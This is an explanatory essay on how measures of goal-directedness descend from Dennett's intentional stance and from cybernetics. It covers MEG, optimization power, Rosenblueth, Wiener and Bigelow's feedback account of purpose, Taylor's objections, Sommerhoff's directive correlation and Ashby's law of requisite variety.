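# The Intentional Stance and Cybernetics as Sources of Two Families of Goal-Directedness Measures

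## What are the two families of measures, and what does tracing them back mean?

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to behave in ways directed at some end. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which is not. Most people can easily tell such cases apart, but it is harder to say what distinguishes them, and harder still to measure it. Biologists would like a measure so that they can compare species or follow trends in evolution, as *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) proposes. AI safety researchers want one because many of the harms they fear would come from systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

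Two families of measures assess goal-directedness from a system's behavior, without searching inside the system for a stored goal. Behavioral-fit measures score how well we can predict what a system does by assuming it pursues some goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Outcome-robustness measures score how narrow a set of outcomes a system reaches, or how reliably it reaches them despite disturbance. This family includes "optimization power" from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) and the "optimizing system" from Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020).

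Behavioral-fit measures seem to descend from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The likely source of outcome-robustness measures is cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purpose by negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from a goal to guide behavior that reduces that distance. Gerd Sommerhoff and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later gave more formal accounts of goal-seeking. Checking whether these ancestries are real means examining both the documents and the ideas, and the answer may differ between measures.

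### Four mice and some vocabulary

MacDermott and colleagues explain MEG with the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse smells which side the cheese is on and moves once. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with icy ground, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses one without cheese. Four versions of this example are enough to distinguish most of the ideas discussed here.

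| Mouse | Chance of going left when the cheese is left | Chance of going left when the cheese is right | How often it gets the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking | 100% | 0% | Always |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | Four times in five |
| Always-left | 100% | 100% | Half the time |
| Cheese-avoiding | 0% | 100% | Never |

The two middle columns show the mouse's *policy*. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives a system's action for each situation it observes, including situations that did not come up. On a day when the cheese is on the left, the cheese-seeking mouse and the always-left mouse do the same thing and can be distinguished only by their policies.

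An *outcome* is the resulting state of the world. Here it is cheese or no cheese, though an observer could instead record which square the mouse ends in, and that choice matters. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the supposed agent prefers. MacDermott and colleagues give +1 for cheese and −1 for none, but adding a constant to both numbers or doubling both would leave the preferences unchanged. With only two outcomes, that leaves three utility functions worth distinguishing, which describe a mouse that likes cheese, one that dislikes it and one that does not care.

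A *perturbation* is a change that something outside the system makes while the system is running. Flint gives the everyday example of a dog that is moved a few inches while asleep and still finds its water bowl when it wakes. A mouse that makes only one move has no time to recover from a perturbation, so testing for recovery requires a longer run. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a longer run, in which the cheese is at the far left or far right and the mouse sniffs again before its second step.

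*Bits* measure improbability, and each halving of the possibilities adds one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight possible outcomes. That result is in the top quarter, which takes two halvings, so it counts as two bits. Bits also measure surprise at predictions: a forecaster who gave a probability of one quarter to what then happened is two bits surprised. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.) Even in the same unit, equal values of MEG and optimization power do not mean equal purposefulness, because MEG measures how much a supposed goal reduces surprise at a system's actions, while optimization power measures how rare its outcomes are.

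### Does the mouse have a purpose?

Intuitively, the cheese-seeking mouse is after the cheese. The 80% mouse seems to be after it too, but with a poor sense of smell or wandering attention. The always-left mouse seems to act out of habit and to get the cheese half the time by luck. The cheese-avoiding mouse is harder to interpret. It never gets any cheese, but it avoids the cheese too regularly to be indifferent. It may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese but have a sense of smell that leads it the wrong way.

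A behavioral-fit measure compares a mouse's actual policy with how the mouse would move if it had a supposed goal. The assumption that the mouse wants cheese correctly predicts every move of the cheese-seeking mouse and most moves of the 80% mouse. It doesn't help predict the always-left mouse, which moves left wherever the cheese is. It gets every move of the cheese-avoiding mouse wrong, which is as informative as getting every move right, because the opposite assumption then predicts perfectly.

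Outcome-robustness measures look at where the mouse ends up. Yudkowsky's method uses a preference ordering to calculate the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached. Given a preference for cheese, the always-left mouse does as well as the cheese-seeking mouse when the cheese happens to be on the left. Flint's method is to disturb the system and see whether it still reaches its target. In a long corridor, a cheese-seeking mouse turns round after a shove and heads back to the cheese. The always-left mouse also reliably reaches a narrow target after a shove, but its target is the left wall rather than the cheese. It ends up there wherever it is placed, much as a ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom. Flint counts the ball and its valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one.

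The difference is clearer when Kenton and colleagues add ice, which makes their mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese-seeking mouse then fails to get the cheese one day in four, so it should score lower on a measure of outcome robustness. Its choices haven't changed, though, and we can still predict all of them by assuming that it wants cheese.

A single study can use both approaches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses the agents' actions against a goal and also uses controlled changes to their environment. Combining the two is sensible, but it leaves open what to conclude when their results disagree.

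### Seven intuitions about purpose

People expect several things of a "purpose", and these do not obviously fit together. Seven of them recur in both lines of work.

1. A purpose can fail. The 80% mouse misses one time in five, and few people would infer that it had stopped wanting cheese on those occasions. Rajcic and Søgaard insist on the difference between having a goal and being able to reach it. Their test case is a grid with no cheese in it at all, where, judged by behavior against the best possible policy, searching for cheese looks no different from wandering at random.

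2. A purpose corrects for disturbance. Lee and McShea call this persistence: the tendency to return to a course towards a goal after something pushes the system off it. A torpedo that a passing pod of whales distracts swings back towards its target ship, and a student who stops to greet a friend goes on to her lecture. Such corrections have limits. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which responds to a cold room by making it colder.

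3. A purpose reaches one end by several means. This is plasticity, the tendency to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. The torpedo finds the ship whether its launch point lies to the south or to the west. The cheese-seeking mouse has plasticity in the smallest possible dose, two moves that serve one end.

4. A purposeful system acts on its beliefs. Levine describes a drone that delivers pizza and whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, and anyone who read its goal off the outcome would credit it with a strange ambition. The mouse with the backwards nose is the same case in miniature. Letting beliefs in has a price, since the same behavior is then consistent with many pairings of a belief with a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ascribe the two together,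 as a single imagined environment with a notion of success built into it.

5. A purpose is no accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It does an excellent job of reducing the flow, but in a wider pipe the rock would be no different, so they do not count it as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues use the same intuition to defend an odd-looking choice. Their measure treats consistent avoidance of cheese as just as goal-directed as consistent pursuit of it, on the ground that neither record is likely to be an accident. They allow that someone might prefer to count the avoidance as negative.

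6. Purpose comes in degrees. Levine's scale runs from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being who revises goals over decades, and he asks what exactly increases along it. Lee and McShea regard degrees as a correction to most twentieth-century philosophy on the subject, which sorted systems into goal-directed and not.

7. A purpose belongs to the system and not to the observer. Bedau considers the proposal that a system has a goal only relative to somebody's interest in it, and rejects it. Undiscovered forms of life presumably have goals in which nobody takes an interest, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

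The seventh is the most contested. McGregor and colleagues treat ascribing goals as an optional perspective for an observer, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. A stricter reading of the same intuition requires the goal to originate in the system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal a designer assigns, with a living organization, whose most basic goal is to keep itself in existence. A measure could satisfy Bedau's requirement and still fail this stricter one. For example, a thermostat's set point may be an objective fact about the thermostat even though the householder chose it.

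### Three kinds of link

"This measure comes from that tradition" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The plainest link is a citation in which the people who built the measure say they worked from a named source. MacDermott and colleagues describe their method as "based on Dennett's idea". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set out to define a formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance (prediction from the laws of physics and a system's makeup) and intentional stance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe that definition as explicitly based on the intentional stance. In the cybernetic family, Lee and McShea take persistence and plasticity from Sommerhoff and from the philosopher Ernest Nagel.

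A citation is good evidence that the authors had an idea in mind, but much weaker evidence that their formula captures it. Some authors are careful about how much they claim. McGregor and colleagues say that Dennett inspired their formalism, but that they do not consider it a full formalization of his work.

Two definitions can share a formal structure even if neither cites the other. They share one if we can translate the terms of one into the terms of the other and get the same results for the same systems. For example, Flint's optimizing system moves to a small target set from a wide range of starting points, which is close to plasticity, and does so despite perturbations, which is close to persistence. Yet Flint explains the notion through dynamical systems theory, as a system with attractors, which are states that the surrounding states evolve towards. People can arrive at the same structure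 independently or take it from a common source that none of them mentions, so a successful translation shows that two definitions have the same content but not how they are historically related.

The weakest kind of connection is a resemblance that a reader notices afterwards when comparing two works. For example, Kenton and colleagues list several earlier characterizations of agents, with separate entries for the intentional stance, the cybernetics of Ashby and Wiener, the proposal of Orseau and colleagues, and Flint's. They write that their own definition may be an alternative to the intentional stance and cybernetics definitions or an elaboration of them, depending on how one interprets those. Such a loose resemblance cannot show that one work drew on another, though it can suggest where to look for shared structure.

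These distinctions matter because the documents do not pair each family neatly with one source. Yudkowsky scores outcomes, but he also uses the phrase "intentional stance" in discussing when it is worth talking about an optimizer. He says it is worthwhile when knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is allows a shorter description of what happens next, and when no better description makes the mind unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, he remarks, we don't need to say that it wants to. The same applies to the mouse that always turns left.

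## What did Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow mean by purpose?

The cybernetic account of purpose grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that used tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. The project was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, with the gap between shell and aircraft as the error to reduce.

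Engineers already knew negative feedback well. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces it back to a water clot built by Ktesibios in Alexandria in the third century BC. It worked much like a modern toilet tank, where a float sinks with the water and opens a valve, then rises with the incoming water until the valve closes. The new idea was that one analysis could cover machines, animals and people. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued for it in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page paper that classifies behavior and defends purpose as a scientific concept, which they admit was "rather discredited" at the time.

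### Studying things from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by distinguishing two ways to study an object. A "functional" study examines the object's structure and internal organization. A "behavioristic" study examines only the object's outputs, which are the changes it produces in its surroundings, and how they relate to its inputs, which are outside events that change the object in any way. They choose the behavioristic method and define behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings.

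This method treats machines and organisms alike because their broad classes of behavior are the same, even though they have little in common internally. A television receiver of the time processed an image one point at a time, about 20 million times a second, while a human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, quotes a 1945 paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener add that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. An account of purpose in terms of inputs and outputs should therefore apply to anything that behaves in the right way, whatever it is made of.

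### Which behavior is purposeful?

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide behavior into two classes, then divide one of those classes in two, and so on. They first divide it by the source of its energy. In active behavior, the object supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store it filled earlier. In passive behavior, the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone or a bird soars on the wind.

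Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify active behavior as either purposeful or purposeless, which they also call random. Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time ..." with another object or event. For a torpedo, this could be contact with a ship.

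Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the argument that all machines are purposeful because people build them for a purpose, and they give three counterexamples. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite aim, but reaching a goal is not part of how it works, and its owner can just as well fire it at random. By contrast, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers itself to the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful" and note that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

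Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then divide purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal change what the object does while it is acting. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but does not use feedback, because it is so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to correct it. A torpedo that keeps adjusting its course to the ship does use feedback, and they call only this kind of behavior "teleological." The cheese-seeking mouse does not use feedback when it sniffs once and makes one move, but it does in the long corridor, where it sniffs again before its second step.

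Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow make no great claims for their scheme. Each division is based on one feature that interests them and groups together everything that lacks it, however varied. They say behavior could be sorted equally well in other ways, for example by whether output is proportional to input.

### How negative feedback works and fails

Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns to it as input, and this may simply add to the original signal, as in some electrical amplifiers. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the narrower sense, in which the error remaining at a given time controls what the object does next.

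Suppose a machine starts 8 units from its goal and at each step removes a share *k* of the remaining error. The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. The error is positive when the machine is short of the goal and negative when it has gone past.

| Share removed (*k*) | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Approaches the goal smoothly |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, but by less each time |
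| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings back and forth forever |
| 2.2 | 8, −9.6, 11.5, −13.8 | Overshoots by more each time |
| −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | Moves away (positive feedback) |

The machine approaches its goal only if *k* is between 0 and 2. At 2.2 it still turns towards the goal at every step, and the size of the error still determines the size of the correction, but it overshoots so far that each correction leaves it further away. The essay's example is a machine that follows a moving light. If it badly overshoots, the light gives it an even stronger stimulus to turn back, so it overshoots again in the other direction, and the swings grow until it misses the light.

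Wiener and Bigelow knew this problem from machines, and Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether anything similar happened to people. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth answered at once that it did. Doctors called it purpose tremor and often found it in patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they are asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the glass swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the likeness so vivid that they hypothesized that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The analogy gave physiologists something to test, but even a correct hypothesis about the cerebellum would not show that purpose *is* feedback.

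The tremor also shows that a system can have a purpose without achieving it. The essay describes the patient's purpose as unfulfilled, so the patient still has one. But an observer who recorded only the distances for the machine in the fourth row (8, 9.6, 11.5, 13.8) might well conclude that it was avoiding its goal. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose criticism Nahas discusses, argued that we can call the tremor a failure only because the patient wants to drink. Similarly, we can call the machine's movements a failure only because it had a goal of zero before its first move.

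#### Prediction

Correcting errors is not enough to catch a goal that keeps moving. If the goal moves 1 unit further away after every step, the machine with *k* = 0.5 has errors of 8, 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and it ends up trailing the goal by 2 units. If it aims 2 units ahead of the goal each time, it moves 1 unit further per step, because it covers half the distance to where it aims. This offsets the goal's movement, and the errors go back to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

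The essay therefore ends by dividing feedback behavior into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, because the cat has to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. An anti-aircraft gunner has much the same problem. Using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

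An object's senses limit what it can predict. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggest that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information and prediction also requires information about time. Internal organization is another limit. They think a rat or a dog probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. They offer no experiments in support, but the idea is still useful for a theory of purpose because it lets us rank purposeful systems by what they can do, rather than just sort them into two groups.

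#### Teleology without a cause in the future

Traditional teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects, as if the ship's sinking tomorrow could steer the torpedo today. Negative feedback avoids this problem because the torpedo's current error steers it. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that teleology in their sense is compatible with determinism. They also make the stranger claim that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality", although feedback seems clearly causal. Nahas suggests that they assigned causes to the functional study of an object and purposes to the behavioristic study, so that a purpose could not be a cause of any kind. This reading fits the essay's final paragraph, which contrasts teleology with "functional relationships", but it makes the account less ambitious, because calling the torpedo purposeful would then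 classify its behavior without explaining it.

### Is purpose a matter of interpretation?

The definition of purposeful behavior depends on the words "may be interpreted", which Rosenblueth and colleagues expect readers to find too vague. They reply that the purpose of a voluntary human act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". When we decide to lift a glass of water and drink, they argue, we select a purpose and the movements follow automatically, without our ordering particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain sets off the movements without the purpose, and they think this is why physiologists had had so little success in explaining voluntary action.

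The argument is reasonable, but it abandons the behavioristic method. The difference between deciding to drink and having an electrode in one's brain lies inside the body, and in principle the arm could move the same way in both cases. Our awareness of our choices is not an output either. The argument also doesn't help with the torpedo, which has no such awareness. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because it has a target-seeking mechanism, and the obvious way to find a mechanism is to open the torpedo up. One could keep to inputs and outputs by moving the ship and watching whether the torpedo turns, but they do not propose this as a test.

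The stricter definition of teleology also depends on interpretation. Error controls teleological behavior, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Somebody therefore has to choose a goal before any error can be measured. If the goal of the machine with *k* = 0.5 is at zero, its errors are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If we decide that its goal is 3 units short of that point, the same movements give errors of 5, 1, −1 and −2, and the machine seems to pass its goal and keep going. Only a goal at zero makes every step halve the error, which is a good reason to prefer that interpretation, and this reason comes entirely from the machine's behavior. For voluntary acts, however, the three claimed that purpose is a physiological fact, and they never say which of these two kinds of support a torpedo's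 purpose rests on.

After their torpedo example, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that their definition of purposeful behavior is relatively vague and "hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because it is useful.

### Does all purpose need feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a class of purposeful behavior that has no feedback, but shortly afterward they write, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". Their reason is that an object needs some signals from a goal "at some time" if it is to attain that goal. Nahas takes them to be using "feedback" in two ways. On this reading, all purposeful behavior needs a signal from the goal to start it, and teleological behavior needs signals throughout.

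This works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but it stretches the definition, which requires control by the error that remains during the movement. It works less well for the essay's other example, a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light, so no signal from the goal reaches it. If a signal reached anyone, it was the person who aimed the machine. But a person also aims a gun, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow have just denied that a gun is intrinsically purposeful. They would have to deny that the machine is purposeful, accept that the gun is, or give up the claim that all purpose needs a signal from the goal.

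The easiest fix is to treat feedback and good aim as two ways to achieve a purpose. The snake then still has a purpose, but purpose no longer consists of feedback.

### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor explains in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that he thought the essay deserved a closer look because Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) was widely read and presented the essay as the program for a large body of experiments. The journal *Philosophy of Science* printed his comments in October 1950, followed directly by Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener complain at the start that Taylor objects to almost everything in the essay. They list his objections to the criteria for purpose, the definition of behavior, the treatment of vagueness, the word "correlation" and the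 idea that a system may reach a final condition.

Some of the criticism is minor. For example, Taylor points out that if behavior is any change with respect to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move, as with a lamp post beside a busy road. This does little harm, because the lamp post supplies no energy and so its behavior is passive.

The point about "correlation" is more serious. The essay uses the word once and does not define it, so Taylor gives it its ordinary meaning, that two things stand in some mutual relationship. Nearly everything ends up in such a relationship with something. Nahas reports two of the cases that Taylor built on this. A clock that breaks down at exactly midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a final condition with a definite correlation in time to another event. A roulette wheel tends to stop in a particular place if someone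 adds a weight to it. By the 1943 definition, both the broken clock and the rigged wheel would have purposes of their own.

### What the reply answers

The reply is persuasive on one point. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sense organs and controls were driving it instead of a person. It is hard to think of one, because a bystander who can tell that the car is chasing the man has the same evidence in both cases.

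They also dismiss the purposes of a machine's designers as irrelevant. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", thinks they are only half right. The designers' purposes do not distinguish a torpedo from a hunting rifle, which also serves human purposes, so the dismissal is well founded when the question is whether the torpedo seeks ships. But we cannot explain why the torpedo has that goal without mentioning the people who built it.

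According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to the weighted roulette wheel by revising their classification to include passive purposeful behavior, with the wheel and a compass as examples. This is consistent, but it makes the category very broad. If a compass needle that settles on north is purposeful, then a pendulum that settles at its lowest point seems to be purposeful too, and Bedau used such a pendulum as an example of something with no goal.

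Feedback alone may not keep the needle out of the narrower, teleological class. Taylor restates negative feedback as an object's behavior having effects that act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. This version doesn't mention a goal, and a needle pushed slightly off north comes close to satisfying it, since the further it turns, the harder the magnetic field pulls it back. The torpedo differs more clearly from the needle in carrying its own energy. The distinction between active and passive behavior therefore mattered more than it seemed to in 1943, but the revision removes it from the definition of purpose. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that the critics attacked the behaviorism and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted feedback more or less on intuition.

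In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also name the goals of various machines. The goal of a torpedo that follows sound, as Rózsahegyi reports, is the source of the sound. A light-seeking machine's goal is the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit. These are all objects, whereas the 1943 definition made the goal a final condition. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later argued that a final condition does not exist yet and cannot send signals, so whatever guides the machine must be an object that is there all along. Goals that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail, make this harder still. But the object alone does not determine the machine's purpose, since Rosenblueth and Wiener allow that a machine may have light as a positive goal, which it seeks, or as a negative goal, which it avoids. Two machines can thus respond to the same lamp and have opposite purposes,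 like the cheese-seeking and cheese-avoiding mice.

As Rózsahegyi presents the cybernetic position, where a clock's hands stop has nothing to do with how it ran beforehand, and the clock that stops at midnight would have run the same way if it had been going to stop at some other time. Likewise, a gun fires the same way whether or not anything is in front of it, whereas a torpedo changes course when a ship appears. This is a good answer to Taylor, but it is not part of the 1943 definition, which depends only on the final condition the object reaches. Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted in 1950, in a passage that Nahas quotes, that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of whatever performs it. But an observer cannot recognize purpose from a single act, since a clock stopping at midnight and a torpedo hitting a ship both reach a final condition. The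 observer would have to know what each would have done in other circumstances, and Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology*, published the same year, made a range of such circumstances part of its definition.

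## How did Sommerhoff and Ashby define goal-seeking without a mind?

Sommerhoff approached purpose from biology rather than engineering. He thought the fundamental problem of theoretical biology was to explain how huge numbers of atoms, each obeying only physics and chemistry, can combine into activity that looks purposeful. His answer was directive correlation, a relation between physical events at three successive times. Its definition does not refer to awareness, desire or feedback.

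### Directive correlation

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate Sommerhoff's scheme with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The bird's flight just before the shot affects where the hunter aims, through his eyes, and where the bird is when he fires, through ordinary mechanics. Sommerhoff calls the earlier event the *coenetic variable* (from the Greek for "common") because the other two events both depend on it. The hunter's aim is the *response*, the bird's position when he fires is the *environmental circumstance*, and the result, that the shot hits the bird, is the *focal condition*.

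Write *r*(*c*) for the response that follows when the coenetic variable has the value *c*, and *e*(*c*) for the circumstance that follows. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, in respect of the focal condition, if there is a range of possible values of *c* for which three things are true:

1. Changing *c* changes both *r*(*c*) and *e*(*c*).
2. For every *c* in the range, including values that did not occur, *r*(*c*) and *e*(*c*) together bring about the focal condition.
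3. If *c* and *c*′ are different, *r*(*c*) and *e*(*c*′) together do not bring it about.

An accidental hit fails this test. If the gun goes off by accident and hits the pheasant, the shot would have gone to the same place even if the bird had taken another path, and so would have missed. A method that works whatever happens also fails. A hunter who stretched a net across the whole valley would catch the bird on any path without matching anything to its flight.

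The definition also handles two cases that were problems for the 1943 essay. Taylor's clock broke down at exactly midnight on New Year's Eve, but presumably no change in earlier conditions would have moved the breakdown and the arrival of midnight together, in which case the breakdown was not directed at midnight. The correlation between a gun's aim and the bird runs through the hunter's eyes and arms, so the hunter and gun together are directed at the bird, but the gun alone is not. The same is true of a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object it cannot detect.

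Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require a cause in the future. The focal condition comes last and causes nothing, and the aim matches the bird's position because both have a common cause in the past. The 1943 essay used a feedback loop to avoid backward causation, but Sommerhoff needs only the common cause.

### How wide a range, and how long ago?

In the mouse example, the coenetic variable is the placing of the cheese. It determines both where the cheese is and what the mouse smells, and so which way the cheese-seeking mouse moves. A mouse gets the cheese if it goes to the side where the cheese is, and fails if it goes to the other side. The cheese-seeking mouse therefore meets Sommerhoff's condition. The always-left mouse does not, because it would have gone left wherever the cheese was.

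The always-left mouse doesn't count as goal-seeking even if we choose a different focal condition, such as reaching the left square. It always reaches that square, but it goes left whichever side the cheese is on, so it isn't matching its move to anything. The cheese-avoiding mouse does count if the focal condition is "no cheese".

Sommerhoff measures the degree of directive correlation by the range of variation over which it holds. The cheese-seeking mouse can cope with two positions, and a mouse that could find cheese in any of eight squares would have a higher degree. Lee and McShea group Sommerhoff with Nagel as drawing a line between plastic and non-plastic systems, but this leaves out his account of degrees. Sommerhoff's measure does not rank two hunters if one can hit low, fast birds and the other can hit high, slow ones, because neither range includes the other.

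Sommerhoff distinguishes immediate, learned and evolved adaptation by how far back in time the coenetic variable is, from moments to many generations. When an animal shivers in a sudden draught, a draught that began seconds ago both cools the animal and sets off the shivering. If the animal has also learned to avoid a draughty corner, the relevant event happened earlier in its own life. The shivering reflex suits a cold climate because natural selection shaped it under conditions that existed long before the animal was born and have lasted into the present.

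Whether a habit is purposeful depends on how far back we look. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, notes that an experimenter can take a rat at random, teach it to run either left or right by choosing the shape of the maze, and later teach it the opposite. Suppose the always-left mouse got its habit from an experimenter who decided to put the food on the left and has kept it there ever since. That decision fixed both the habit and the position of the food, and the opposite decision would have changed both. The mouse's turn to the left is therefore directively correlated with the food over the weeks since training, but not over the seconds since this morning's cheese was put down.

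In a related distinction, Ashby points out that "adaptation" can mean either the development of a mechanism, as when a species evolves shivering or an animal learns a trick, or the mechanism going into action on a particular occasion.

### Ashby's stable systems

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby tries to explain how a nervous system made of mechanical parts can produce adaptive behavior. He starts from stability. When a stable system is displaced from its resting state, its next movements depend on the displacement and bring it back. If a pendulum is pulled to the right, for example, a force develops to the left. Ashby remarks that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the center, and he is happy to call such behavior goal-seeking as long as nobody reads any metaphysics into it. The pendulum therefore has a goal in Ashby's sense, although Bedau uses it as an example of a system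 without one.

Ashby is more selective, counting behavior as adaptive only if it keeps an animal's *essential variables*, the quantities on which its life depends, within physiological limits. The glucose in human blood, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If the level drops below about 0.07 per cent, adrenaline causes the liver to release glucose from its stores. If it rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood.

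The same criterion covers learned behavior. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat settles at a comfortable distance, moves back if the fire grows hotter and comes closer if it dies down. Its skin now stays at a moderate temperature, so we can tell without looking into its brain that the cat has adapted.

Survival is a much better standard of adaptation for cats than for people. Ashby asks whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and admits the question is not easy to answer. He says he is dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

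### A game against disturbances

Stability describes a system's return after a displacement, but an animal often does better to act before anything goes wrong. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby covers both cases by treating regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. Player D, the source of disturbances, chooses a row. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. The entry where they cross is the outcome, and only some outcomes are acceptable.

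Some tables make R's task too easy. If the same move by R leads to the same outcome under two disturbances, R can get that outcome both times without telling the disturbances apart. Ashby therefore begins with tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so no single move can reach the target against two different disturbances. This has much the same effect as Sommerhoff's requirement about mismatched pairs.

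Suppose the weather warms a room by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 8, and an air conditioner can cool it by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. Each entry is the final change in the room's temperature.

| Warming from outside | Cool by 0 | Cool by 1 | Cool by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |
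| 6 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | **6** |

With no cooling, nine disturbances give nine outcomes. The choices in bold reduce these to three, and no strategy can reduce them further. Each column contains a given outcome at most once, so three columns can produce that outcome for at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances therefore produce at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. To keep the room at exactly 0 every time, the air conditioner would need nine settings.

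Ashby calls the number of distinguishable possibilities *variety* and usually measures it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

This is the *law of requisite variety*. The air conditioner faces 3.17 bits of variety in disturbances and has 1.58 bits in its responses, so at least 1.58 bits remain in the outcomes. The law is a theorem about what one can arrange in a rectangular table, so no machine can break it, however clever. It gives only a minimum, which R may be unable to reach. In one of Ashby's own tables, with nine disturbances and three responses, the minimum is three outcomes, but the best strategy leaves five.

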